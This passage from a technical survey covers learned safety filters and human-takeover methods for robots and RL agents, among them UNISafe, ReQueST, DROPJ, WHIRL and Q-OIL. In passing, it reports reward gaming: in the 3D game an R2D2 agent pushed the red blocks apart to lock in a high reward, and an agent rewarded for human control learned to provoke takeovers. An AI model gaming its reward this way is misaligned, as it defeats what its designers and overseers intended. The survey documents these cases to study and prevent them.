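UNISafe uses an ensemble of five or ten small networks that predict the next compressed state. Each network outputs a bell curve instead of a single value. A wide curve may only mean that the outcome varies by chance, as when a block slides a little further on some tries than on others. More data would not remove that variation, but it would help when the networks predict narrow curves around different values, because that disagreement comes from too little training data.

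The uncertainty measure u is the spread of the networks' combined prediction minus the average spread of their separate predictions. Spread here is a form of entropy, so it is on a logarithmic scale. The subtraction removes the noise that the networks agree on. The table applies the published formula to two networks that predict how far a block will slide.

| First network | Second network | u |
|---|---|---|
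| 10 cm, give or take 5 | 10 cm, give or take 5 | 0 |
| 5 cm, give or take 1 | 15 cm, give or take 1 | 0.69 |
| 5 cm, give or take 10 | 15 cm, give or take 10 | 0.12 |

The average predictions are 10 centimetres apart in both the second and third rows, so a plain measure of disagreement would give both rows the same score. UNISafe gives the second row a much higher score because each network there assigns nearly all its probability to a different answer.

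Seo and colleagues then count high uncertainty as a failure. The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the highest uncertainty the filter tolerates and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier recognizes a failure or if u exceeds ε. The rest of the equation stays the same, so the filter keeps away from states that lead inevitably into unfamiliar territory, just as it keeps away from states that lead inevitably to a spill. In MBHI, which averages over its ensemble, the same disagreement would lower the estimate of danger.

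The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction, the technique that JEPA-Shield uses to set the width of its tubes. For the Jenga experiment described below, the procedure was:

1. Set aside 30 recorded runs that the networks did not train on.
2. For each run, calculate u at every step and find the level that 90 percent of the steps stay within.
3. Sort the 30 levels and use the 28th smallest as ε.

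### From a simulated car to a Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues first varied how much information about danger the car's training data contained. Every data set had 1,000 drives by an expert who avoided all irrecoverable states, plus a number of drives with random steering, some of which hit the obstacle. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states.

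| Random drives | Latent Safety Filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

The older filter did no better than chance with no random drives, but the two filters were equally good with 500. Accounting for uncertainty can therefore make up for missing examples of failure, which matters most on a real robot, where such examples are hard to collect.

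In a harder simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The results come from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

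Separating ignorance from noise let the arm finish more often, because the filter no longer treated ordinary randomness as unsafe. It did not make the arm safer in this task, since the version with plain disagreement had slightly fewer failures than the standard one. When Seo and colleagues used a different task policy, the older filter increased failures from 44 to 51 percent. UNISafe reduced them to 15 percent but left 28 percent of the runs unfinished.

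In the real-world test, a Franka arm played Jenga, pulling a block from a tower and placing it on top. The training data contained 720 runs, including 90 in which the tower fell. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 recorded movements that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82 percent of the replays with the older filter and in 8 percent with UNISafe, the largest difference in their experiments. The replays measured only prevention, so a filter that blocked all movement would have had no falls. In separate trials with a human operator, UNISafe did allow careful tilting and pulling, and it corrected erratic movements.

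If even the fallback's action has uncertainty above ε, an extended version of UNISafe stops the arm and asks a human for help. It continued when the target block had a new color and stopped when the scene looked very different from the training data. Stopping is safe only if the arm can stand still without causing an accident, which may not be true when a block is half out of the tower.

### What the calibration assures

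The Jenga threshold, ε, guarantees that if a new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, there is at least a 90 percent chance that at least 90 percent of its steps stay within ε. The filter therefore accepts familiar movements at a chosen rate, which limits how often it wrongly flags them as unfamiliar.

The guarantee does not limit how many dangers the filter misses. The 30 calibration runs contain only familiar steps, so they don't show how high u will be in an unfamiliar situation. If u were a random number, the guarantee would still hold, but the threshold would accept roughly nine in ten dangerous steps as well as roughly nine in ten familiar ones. UNISafe detects dangerous steps only to the extent that its networks disagree on them, and conformal prediction can't establish that they do. Seo and colleagues describe the guarantee as covering one component, not the whole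 filter, and warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

Calibrating a filter to limit missed dangers requires examples of unsafe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets the threshold using held-out unsafe actions. The filter gives each action a danger score and rejects those that score at or above the threshold. With 99 unsafe actions and a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of their scores. A new unsafe action then has at most a 5 percent chance of getting through. A permitted miss rate of 5 percent requires at least 19 labelled unsafe actions, and a rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

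The rate of false alarms, or safe actions refused, is not controlled here. If the danger score were random, the filter would let through about 5 percent of the unsafe actions and also only about 5 percent of the safe ones. Mootz and colleagues show that compressing the image can force the filter to refuse safe actions, because it must treat a safe and an unsafe situation alike if they have the same compressed description. In a navigation task, they compared three designs at the same permitted miss rate. The design with a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

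The bound on missed dangers holds only if the new dangers come from the same source as the recorded ones and the fallback can keep the system safe after every rejection. The bound also applies to each unsafe action separately, so an agent that attempts 1,000 of them could get about 50 past the filter.

In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) also calibrate on examples of failure, and they let the user specify the failure at run time with a picture. The guarantee covers how reliably the filter recognizes a state as similar to the picture, but not the learned value V, which determines when the filter steps in. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) let the user describe the failure in words, and found that the filter transferred only partly to descriptions not seen in training.

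### When the networks agree and are wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed a case that UNISafe's ensemble can't detect. They added a slippery zone in which the simulated car moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The networks had all learned from the same normal drives, so they agreed on a wrong prediction. The uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

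Their filter measures the model's error as the distance between the compressed state it predicted and the one observed through the cameras one step later. The filter then draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and bases its decision on the lowest V it finds inside. When the predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the errors rose, the ball grew, and the filter steered away in time.

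The program adjusts the radius as the robot moves. In the arm experiments, it aims for a radius that one error in five exceeds. It sets the radius so that a certain percentage of past errors stay within it. This percentage starts at 80, rises by 4 points whenever a new error exceeds the radius, and falls by 1 point otherwise. The radius can't exceed a limit calculated from earlier recordings. At the start of a run, when there are few errors to go by, the program uses this limit as the radius.

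Cao and Bansal tested the new filter on a simulated Franka arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures of the methods they compared. When they gave the world model delayed images or the wrong time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar, and the arm often stalled. The new filter had the highest success rate.

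A real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed successful and failed throws with four filters, 480 times in total. When they jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many of the failures, while the original Latent Safety Filter prevented few. When they delayed the images by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others. The new filter's search takes 40 milliseconds per decision, within the 67 available.

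Cao and Bansal also prove a bound on how often the model's error exceeds the radius. For a ten-second run with the real arm's settings, the theorem gives at least a 75 percent chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56 percent of the steps. Even a much tighter bound would limit only prediction errors, not accidents, because V can be wrong for states inside the ball. The method is also reactive. The filter can learn that the ground is slippery only after the car slides, which is too late if the first slide causes an accident.

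### How much the imagined outcome adds

Latent Safety Filters and UNISafe both learn V from outcomes that the world model predicts. WAtcher, the robot-arm system that scores an imagined video of its next movements, instead learns to estimate danger from actual outcomes, in a simulator or on the arm. During training, its risk network receives the imagined images and a record of whether the movement caused an accident, so it can learn to allow for errors that the video model makes regularly.

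Shan and colleagues trained the risk network with and without the imagined images to measure how much they helped. Adding images of the proposed commands' outcome raised balanced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, to 89.7 percent. The gain was 7.9 points for slips and falls but only 2.6 for unwanted contacts, which are often apparent from the commands and the current view alone. Images of the outcome of the policy's usual movements, instead of the proposed commands, added only 1.1 points. The forecast therefore has to show the consequences of the specific action the filter is checking.

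In the 60 staged runs on the real arm, a collision check based on a depth camera left 19 hazards and WAtcher left 6. In 60 further runs with no obstacle, WAtcher raised three false alarms.

WAtcher does not measure its own uncertainty, and its accuracy fell from 92.1 percent on new scenes of familiar tasks to 75.9 percent on unfamiliar tasks. Shan and colleagues also left out one kind of accident at a time during training and tested whether the network could still detect it. On average, it caught 61 percent of these accidents. Training on cases where the arm pushed into objects helped the network detect collisions with the table, and it caught 78 percent of them. Training on objects released too early helped much less with objects that slip gradually from the gripper, and it caught only 44 percent of those cases.

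## People judging imagined trajectories: ReQueST

A blocker needs examples of catastrophe, and the ways HIRL, MBHI and WAtcher obtained them could cause real accidents outside a simulator. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed having people judge trajectories that exist only in a learned model. They called the method ReQueST, for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization.

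### From recordings to a working agent

ReQueST trains a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would score a situation. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Someone records the environment, ideally while a person who knows its dangers operates the machine safely. The recordings need no labels.
2. The program trains a dynamics model on the recordings.
3. It composes an imagined trajectory inside that model and shows it to a person.
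4. The person scores each step, for instance as good, neutral or unsafe.
5. The program trains an ensemble of reward models on the scores and returns to step 3, until the person is satisfied.
6. The agent acts in the real environment by model predictive control (MPC). The dynamics model predicts where each plan leads, and the reward model scores the result.

Examples don't become rarer as the agent improves, as they did in HIRL, because ReQueST can compose another dangerous trajectory whenever it needs one. It uses gradients to adjust the imagined actions, as MBHI's planner does, and aims for four kinds of trajectory:

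- Trajectories on which the reward models disagree most, because a person's answer there is the most informative.
- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which reveal situations that the reward model wrongly considers good. Without this check, the agent would seek them out.
- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger. In a racing game, these showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible.
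- Trajectories unlike any the person has judged so far, which widen the range of situations.

The finished agent has no separate override, so MPC carries out the best plan it has found even if every plan it found is dangerous. The same scores could train a blocker like MBHI's, and a fallback policy could take over when it blocks a plan.

### The first tests, with simulated users

A companion article, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), describes two tests in which a program stood in for the person. In the first, an agent on a flat square had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started near the goal in training but near the trap in the final test. An agent that learns only from its own training runs finds the goal at once and never discovers the trap. ReQueST generated hypothetical positions in and around the trap and collected the program's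 answers about them. As the number of answers grew, the crash rate in the final test fell from about 90 percent to zero, and the agent reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80 percent of attempts. When the answers concerned only random trajectories, or only those with high predicted reward, the agent still crashed 70 to 90 percent of the time.

The second test was Car Racing, a video game where the goal is to cover as much new road as possible and stay off the grass. ReQueST earned a reward of nearly 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000. Making the imagined trajectories more informative made them less realistic, and the best balance differed between tasks.

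These tests showed that a reward model can learn about danger from imagined behavior, but not that safe recordings are enough, because the dynamics models learned from random exploration, which could itself be unsafe.

### Apples, a cliff edge and 170 hours of human work

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used paid contractors instead of simulated users, in a 3D game seen from the agent's viewpoint. The agent has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the agent's reward depends on the distance between two red blocks. Bumping into a block corrupts that reward, so touching one counts as unsafe.

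Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid the danger, and produced about 15,000 recordings. To judge the agent's behavior, a contractor watched imagined clips of 50 frames, less than a second of play, and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The program made 500 clips from random actions and 200 by maximizing or minimizing the predicted reward.

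The judging took ten hours, or 6 percent of the 170 hours in total. At the paper's estimate of 90 seconds per curve, it would have taken 17.5 hours. HIRL needed 4.5 hours for an Atari game, so ReQueST did not save labor, though the games are too different for a close comparison. ReQueST did change the kind of work, since nobody had to wait for a learning agent to try something dangerous and then stop it in time.

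At the cliff edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. R2D2, a standard model-free method, ate all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. It received a penalty of 1 for each fall, and failed to learn the task when the penalty was 5 or 10. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them caused by contractors' mistakes. Even a twentyfold reduction from 900 leaves 45 falls, which would be too many on a real cliff. Rahtz and colleagues did not try hard to prevent these mistakes, and they expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

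With the red blocks, R2D2 barely attempted the task. It pushed the blocks apart instead, which fixed its reward at a high level for the rest of the episode. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because its rewards came from human judgment rather than from the blocks. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

The agent was also far too slow to control a real machine. Fifty computers needed about 15 minutes to plan 15 seconds of play, and the agent carried out 50 actions, nearly a second's worth, before it planned again. The researchers chose some of the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" game and comparing the results, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world task. The count of accidents during training does not include any accidents in those trials.

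### Preferences and reasons in 2026

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, published in July 2026 by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, simplifies the search for informative trajectories. In their method, DROPJ, a person drives inside the world model and deliberately visits dangerous places. Ten imagined drives of about 30 seconds each were enough for Car Racing.

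The program then cuts the drives into clips of 20 steps and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe, and if both are, which one is better. The reward model predicts the probability that the person prefers clip 1 as

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If both clips are safe and the person prefers the first, the training target for P is 0.75, which the model meets when R₁ exceeds R₂ by about 1.1. If only the first is safe, the target is 1. No finite difference reaches that, so training keeps pushing the two rewards further apart. The safety answer, which the researchers call a justification, therefore counts for more than an ordinary preference.

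The paper presents this as a theorem, but the proof shows only that safety answers affect the model more strongly during training, and it sets no limit on accidents. If both clips are unsafe, the target is 0.5, so the planner does not learn from these answers to choose the lesser of two violations.

The researchers compared the human time each method needed to produce its best model. DROS uses a person's imagined drives, but with the same kind of labels as ReQueST.

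| Method | Answers | Time spent answering | Time spent producing clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 3,675 | 102 minutes | 242 minutes of computing |
| DROS | 2,205 | 61 minutes | 5 minutes of driving |
| DROPJ | 500 | 66 minutes | 5 minutes of driving |

DROPJ kept the car off the grass significantly better than preferences without safety answers did. The car slowed down for turns, so it covered less road. A second person labelled the same clips, and the resulting agent averaged 2,086 points and never touched the grass in ten test drives. With only ten drives, the true share of drives that touch the grass could still be as high as 26 percent. A model-free agent with access to the game's true reward scored about 2,800 points.

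The two labellers rarely disagreed about danger. Of 600 pairs of clips, 325 had at least one unsafe clip, and the labellers gave different answers on only 2 percent of those that both answered. They disagreed on 23 percent of the pairs in which both clips were safe, but the method tolerates this kind of disagreement much better. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers falsified 60 percent of the answers about safe pairs. It collapsed when they falsified more than 15 percent of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip.

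A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and the person named the most serious danger in each pair. By changing the weight of each danger, the researchers could make the car more careful about one at the expense of another. When they slightly lowered the weight for grass, the car almost stopped hitting potholes but drove on the grass more often. But when they lowered the weight for collisions, the car also hit more potholes, because other cars pushed it into them.

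### Can a model show dangers it never saw?

If every recording is safe, the model has to depict dangers absent from its data. DROPJ avoids this difficulty because the researchers sometimes drove unsafely on purpose when recording the 600 drives for the basic game. In an earlier version of the work, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

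Rahtz and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They removed every recording that contained an accident, trained a new dynamics model, and had contractors judge new clips. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. But the remaining recordings showed the edge and the blocks from nearby, and the contractors had instructions to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close, so the model never had to generate a fall. The experiment supports the narrower claim that near misses can replace accidents when the danger is visible and the agent approaches it gradually.

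The assumption is also plausible when the danger depends on where the agent is rather than on what happens next. In the 2019 navigation task, the model only had to predict the agent's position, and the simulated user knew where the trap was. Similarly, a model that has learned how a robot moves can predict a path into a forbidden room that the robot has never entered.

ReQueST fails when the dangerous event involves physics that the recordings don't contain. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a small change in grip can break the cup. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups instead and hoping that the model generalizes to porcelain ones. The Latent Safety Filter's failure with stiffer sweet bags shows that such generalization is uncertain. An agent that keeps its gripper closed may never need to predict a drop, but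 this doesn't help when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did.

Evidence from recent robot video models is mixed on whether a model trained on successes can also show failures. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still produced realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after touching it. These failures are small departures from normal movements, and the model had already learned from other data before fine-tuning. *MiraBench* (2026) reports a case in which a humanoid robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model showed a clean lift even though its instructions specified a failure. *MiraBench* attributes the error to training mostly on successes, which led the model to reproduce the usual outcome.

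### What a person can tell from a bad forecast

People can at least see that a blurred forecast is wrong. In the 3D game, apples flickered in and out of view, and long forecasts sometimes turned into a jumble of colors. The contractors had instructions to give a score of 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening, the same score as for a bare wall. This is risky because a plan that leads into a blur then looks harmless. UNISafe does the opposite and treats high uncertainty as a failure. DROPJ lets people skip unclear clips, and both labellers skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, because the forecast had visible errors or the case was debatable. Skipping avoids false labels but gives the reward model no guidance about those situations.

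People can also judge what is likely to happen after a clip ends. In the version of Car Racing with obstacles, labellers marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if the clip ended before it hit anything. A program that labelled only collisions would have missed these cases. The researchers think these labels made the agent safer.

A sharp but wrong forecast is much harder to deal with, because the person judges only the picture, not whether the action would lead to it. When the red blocks were out of view at the start of an episode, the 3D model placed them in arbitrary positions. A contractor who marked a near miss with an imaginary block would have labelled the picture correctly, and the reward model would have learned correctly from the label. But the planner would still steer around a block that wasn't there, or into a real one that the forecast had put somewhere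 else. More human judgments can't correct this, because they improve only the reward model.

The same applies to the milk carton. A person would rightly score the clean lift as a success and could not spot the mistake from the video. In UNISafe's example of an imaginary escape, a car jumps out of a forbidden area, and someone who saw that would at least have reason to be suspicious. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped that engineers could eventually test a finished agent inside the learned model before using it for real, but they found that their own model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the game closely enough.

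Adding failures to the training data does not automatically solve the problem. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that training a model on a robot policy's fresh failures made it less optimistic, but it then gave lower values to successful actions as well as failing ones. The paper's method, CureWM, trains a model on altered versions of recorded actions and their verified outcomes. On new examples, the average gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.282, compared with 0.103 for a model trained with every altered action labelled as a failure. But better predictions did not reliably lead to better control, and the hardware tests covered only two objects on one robot. CureWM also requires someone to carry out the altered actions and check what happens, so collecting training examples with porcelain cups would mean breaking some of them.

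## Predicting when the operator will take over: WHIRL on a robot hand

In ReQueST, people judge danger inside a learned model. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents WHIRL, which goes back to having a person watch a real robot. The operator presses a pedal to take control of a robot hand, and a world model learns from these takeovers to predict when the next one will come.

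WHIRL's forecast only influences how the policy learns. The operator remains the blocker throughout training, whereas HIRL uses a trained blocker to block actions.

### From a pedal press to a label

The robot is a Franka arm with a LEAP Hand, which has 16 joints. It starts with a policy that imitates 15 to 30 human demonstrations of the task. That policy stays fixed, and reinforcement learning trains a second network to add small corrections to its commands. Random changes to all 16 joints would usually break the hand's grip, so the corrections combine only three coordinated finger movements.

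When the operator presses the pedal, the arm follows a 3D mouse and the fingers follow a sensor glove. The hand keeps its current pose and copies only the glove's later movements, so the takeover doesn't make the fingers jump. The robot makes 20 decisions a second, and the program records for each one whether the operator was in control. A two-second takeover therefore produces about 40 positive labels, but only the first marks when the operator decided to step in.

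One operator supervised all the training and followed a fixed rule. The operator pressed the pedal only if the arm was about to leave its permitted workspace, the hand was visibly losing its grip, or the hand had dropped the object, and released the pedal once the problem was over. The rule did not allow the operator to correct clumsy movements.

### Four predictions about the next step

The world model works with a compressed description of the camera images, a list of 256 numbers. Given this description and a proposed action, it predicts four things about the next step:

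- the next compressed state, using an ensemble of five networks;
- the reward, meaning whether the robot completes the task;
- whether the episode ends;
- the probability that the operator will be in control.

The look-ahead horizon is one step, which lasts a twentieth of a second. Yin and colleagues found that longer imagined rollouts accumulated errors without improving the estimates.

The first three predictions help to train a critic, the network that estimates future reward. The takeover forecast goes only to the policy. Besides raising the critic's estimate, training adjusts the policy to raise the score

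J = r − d − 0.4p − u.

Here r is the predicted reward, d is the probability that the episode ends, p is the probability of a takeover, and u is the disagreement among the five networks. Completing the task gives a reward of 10, and every other step gives −0.01. If one action has a 60 percent chance of leading to a takeover and another has a 10 percent chance, the difference lowers the first action's score by 0.2, as much as a drop of two percentage points in the chance of immediate success. For most of the task, immediate success isn't possible, so the takeover term can still determine which action scores higher.

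The program gives the whole score less weight where the five networks disagree. At a disagreement of 0.05, the score keeps 12 percent of its full weight. This protects the policy from bad forecasts but also weakens the takeover warning in unfamiliar states, which UNISafe would treat as failures.

The earlier *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used the same kind of forecast to choose actions while the robot was running. Its data came from a wheeled robot that covered 17.4 kilometres of sidewalk, during which a person took over 1,926 times. Its network predicts the chance of a takeover at each step of a planned series of steering commands, and a planner picks the series with the lowest total. On new sidewalks, the robot drove an average of 87.5 metres between takeovers, compared with 13.4 for an imitation policy. WHIRL's finished policy doesn't search this way, so the forecast can't be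 used to catch mistakes after training.

### Why the forecast stays out of the reward

A simpler design penalizes takeovers in the reward. *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (2018) did this by treating every takeover as a failure. Because the expert prevented all the collisions, the agent could learn to avoid them only by learning to avoid takeovers.

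Yin and colleagues object to adding a penalty to the reward because their forecast predicts what an operator will do, not how much harm an accident would cause. The critic would spread the penalty to all the steps that lead up to a takeover. If an operator habitually pressed the pedal too early near the edge of the table, the critic would undervalue safe routes that pass there. The researchers would also have to rebalance the penalty against the success reward for each task.

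WHIRL leaves the reward and the critic unchanged, but it trains the policy on a mixture of reward and takeover avoidance, so the policy can still become too cautious. Their argument that the design leaves the optimal policy unchanged therefore doesn't hold for the policy itself. The design also gives less warning than a safety critic, which can warn several steps ahead, because WHIRL's takeover penalty reaches back only one step. But operators usually step in before a failure, so even this warning tends to come earlier than a prediction that the episode will end.

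*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, uses the opposite design for a robot arm with a gripper. It subtracts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the rewards for the last, second-last and third-last steps before a takeover. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the total penalty stays just under 2 percent of the reward of 10 for success. On the easier of two peg-insertion tasks, the robot reached 100 percent success in 8 minutes with the penalty, but only 92 percent in 30 minutes without it. A small, capped penalty in the reward can therefore work, at least on that task. Neither paper compares the two designs directly.

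Avoiding takeovers is not enough to define a task in either design. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a supervisor who stops a lunar lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid these stops never landed, but it did land when training also kept it close to an earlier policy that encoded some information about the task. WHIRL is less exposed to this problem because it has both a task reward and a fixed imitation policy.

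### Success with the pedal switched off

For the final tests, Yin and colleagues disabled the pedal and kept the operator only for emergency stops. The table shows the number of successful attempts. The long task is to open a drawer, place an object inside and close it again.

| Task | Imitation only | Learning without takeovers | Model-free learning with takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
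| Pick up a cube | 20 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 19 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick and place | 13 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull a drawer | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Long task | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Across all five tasks, WHIRL succeeded in 122 of 130 attempts, compared with 93 for the model-free method with takeovers. Learning without takeovers succeeded 95 times, so human help during training did not raise success on its own. The takeovers may have protected the hardware, which success rates don't measure.

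WHIRL also needed less human control, although the operator still had to watch all the time. On the drawer task, the operator controlled 11.3 percent of the steps in the last five training episodes with the model-free method and 1.8 percent with WHIRL, a reduction of 84 percent. The amounts are small, though. An episode on this task lasts at most 22.5 seconds, so the operator was in control for at most 13 seconds of the five episodes with the model-free method and 2 seconds with WHIRL. On the three picking tasks, both methods ended with no takeovers, and WHIRL got there sooner.

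To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers trained two reduced versions of WHIRL on the LEGO and drawer tasks. One kept the world model but set the weight of the takeover forecast to zero, and the other had no world model. Full WHIRL was the first to need almost no human control, and the version without a world model was the slowest. On the drawer task, the forecast caused more takeovers at first, probably because it had been trained on too few examples. Both the forecast and the rest of the world model seem to reduce human control.

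This comparison covers only the share of human control, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in success comes from the forecast. The paper also gives no figure for how accurately the model predicts takeovers, which anyone who wanted to turn the model into a blocker would need to know.

### One training run and one operator

Each method had one training run per task. In Yin and colleagues' statistical tests, the p-values for WHIRL's advantage over the model-free method are 0.026, 0.026 and 0.008 on the three picking tasks, 0.091 on the drawer and 0.078 on the long task. After a standard correction for running five tests, only the 0.008 result, for pick and place, would remain significant. The tests also account only for luck in the 20 or 30 final attempts, not for whether a second training run would have produced an equally good policy.

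The agreement between tasks is better evidence. If the two methods were equally good and every task had a winner, WHIRL would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. Repeated runs of similar systems can also be consistent. In experiments by Iavorskaia and colleagues, success rates across three runs of the same method never differed by more than 4 percentage points, though these experiments used a simpler gripper and different tasks.

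A more serious limitation is that one operator supervised every method and knew which one was running. The pedal was disabled in the final tests, so the operator couldn't rescue the robot then, but the earlier presses had shaped the training data. The share of human control depends even more directly on when the operator pressed the pedal. The fixed rule leaves less room for bias, but the operator still had to judge when a grip was visibly failing.

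### What a takeover label measures

The rule makes WHIRL's labels consistent, but it also limits what we can learn from them about danger. The researchers set the workspace limits by taking the middle 98 percent of positions recorded in the demonstrations and adding a 2-centimetre margin. An arm that crosses such a limit isn't necessarily about to hit anything, and a program that knows the arm's position could detect the crossing without a person. Dropping a LEGO piece is a failure, but not a catastrophe. On the drawer task, the remaining takeovers were brief corrections at the edge of the arm's reach. The experiments therefore show that the hand learned to need less help, but not that it learned to recognize danger.

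Without a fixed rule, the labels would depend on the operator's judgment and temperament. *RLIF* (2023) models this with a threshold, and an expert steps in only if the robot's action is worse than the best action by more than that amount. *MILE* (2025) assumes that people step in when they predict the robot will fail, so a label can reflect a wrong prediction as well as a real danger. Some of the Tesla drivers interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) took over because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car, and it is unclear whether the car would have crashed. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast reflects the operator's habits and may need to be recalibrated for a more or less cautious person.

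### Takeovers because of stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, November 2026) studied when people take over from a robot. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for a total of about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers used a well-trained agent to estimate how good each state and action was. Just before a takeover, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed.

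However, the participants were told to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the finding partly reflects their instructions. A simulated arm also can't hurt anyone or break, so the study shows that people take over for reasons other than danger, but not how they behave when danger is present.

A rule based on stalled progress was also a weak predictor of individual takeovers. On new data, it caught 61 percent of them, but only 17.5 percent of its alarms were correct. That precision was about twice that of random guessing, and better than that of a rule based on how bad the robot's current action was.

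The participants' corrections were often poor. After a typical correction, the task would take about three times as long to finish as after the best action, and 30 percent of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal. Q-OIL therefore treats corrections as hints about what to explore. It adds a small bonus to the reward for steps under human control, which raises the same problem as WHIRL's penalty would. If the bonus spread to earlier steps, the robot would learn to provoke takeovers, as did the agent that Peng and colleagues rewarded for human control. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The first learns only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first critic's estimate for all later steps. When the researchers used a single critic instead, success fell as they increased the bonus.

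On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 percent of attempts, while a comparable method without the bonus never did. During training, humans controlled the robot for 18.1 percent of steps with Q-OIL, compared with 25.2 percent with the other method.

Q-OIL and WHIRL partly conflict. WHIRL labels every step of a takeover, so it also discourages the policy from returning to states where the operator was already fixing the problem, while Q-OIL rewards the operator's actions in those states. WHIRL could avoid this by labelling only the moment when the operator steps in, but it would then have far fewer positive examples to learn from.

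UniIntervene, from June 2026, goes further by automating the response to stalled progress. Deng and colleagues train a network to estimate how close the robot is to finishing its task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program adds up how far progress has fallen short of 0.005 per step over the last eight steps. At a pace of 0.005, the whole task would take 200 steps. Recent steps count for more, and the total shrinks as the robot approaches its goal, so a brief dip while it adjusts its grip doesn't necessarily trigger a takeover. When the system takes over, it looks up a similar situation in a memory of earlier runs and steers the robot towards a more promising state that followed that situation.

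The labels for this trigger come from a program that searches old recordings for stalls and drops in estimated progress, not from human takeovers. Even so, the system raised average success from 81 to 88 percent and reduced human control. Deng and colleagues conclude that human supervisors spend most of their effort on slow, unproductive exploration, not on catastrophic failure. Their evidence supports this for labor on five tasks, such as folding a towel and inserting a memory module. But the share of steps under human control does not measure how bad an accident would have been, and Deng and colleagues still rely on people for unsafe or unfamiliar situations.

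If people take over mostly because a robot is stuck, a model trained to predict their takeovers may be accurate and still useless for safety. If 99 of 100 takeovers are due to stalled progress and one prevents an accident, a model that recognizes only stalls would predict 99 percent of the takeovers but miss the one that prevents the accident. WHIRL's rule avoids this by forbidding takeovers for slow progress, but it also discards any other concern the operator might have. The operator could instead record the reason for each takeover, much as DROPJ separates safety answers from preferences. If the operator had one pedal for danger and another for lack of progress, the world model could learn a separate forecast for each, and the designer could give the danger forecast much more weight.

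## When the last fallback is a person: the 2018 Tempe crash and takeover studies

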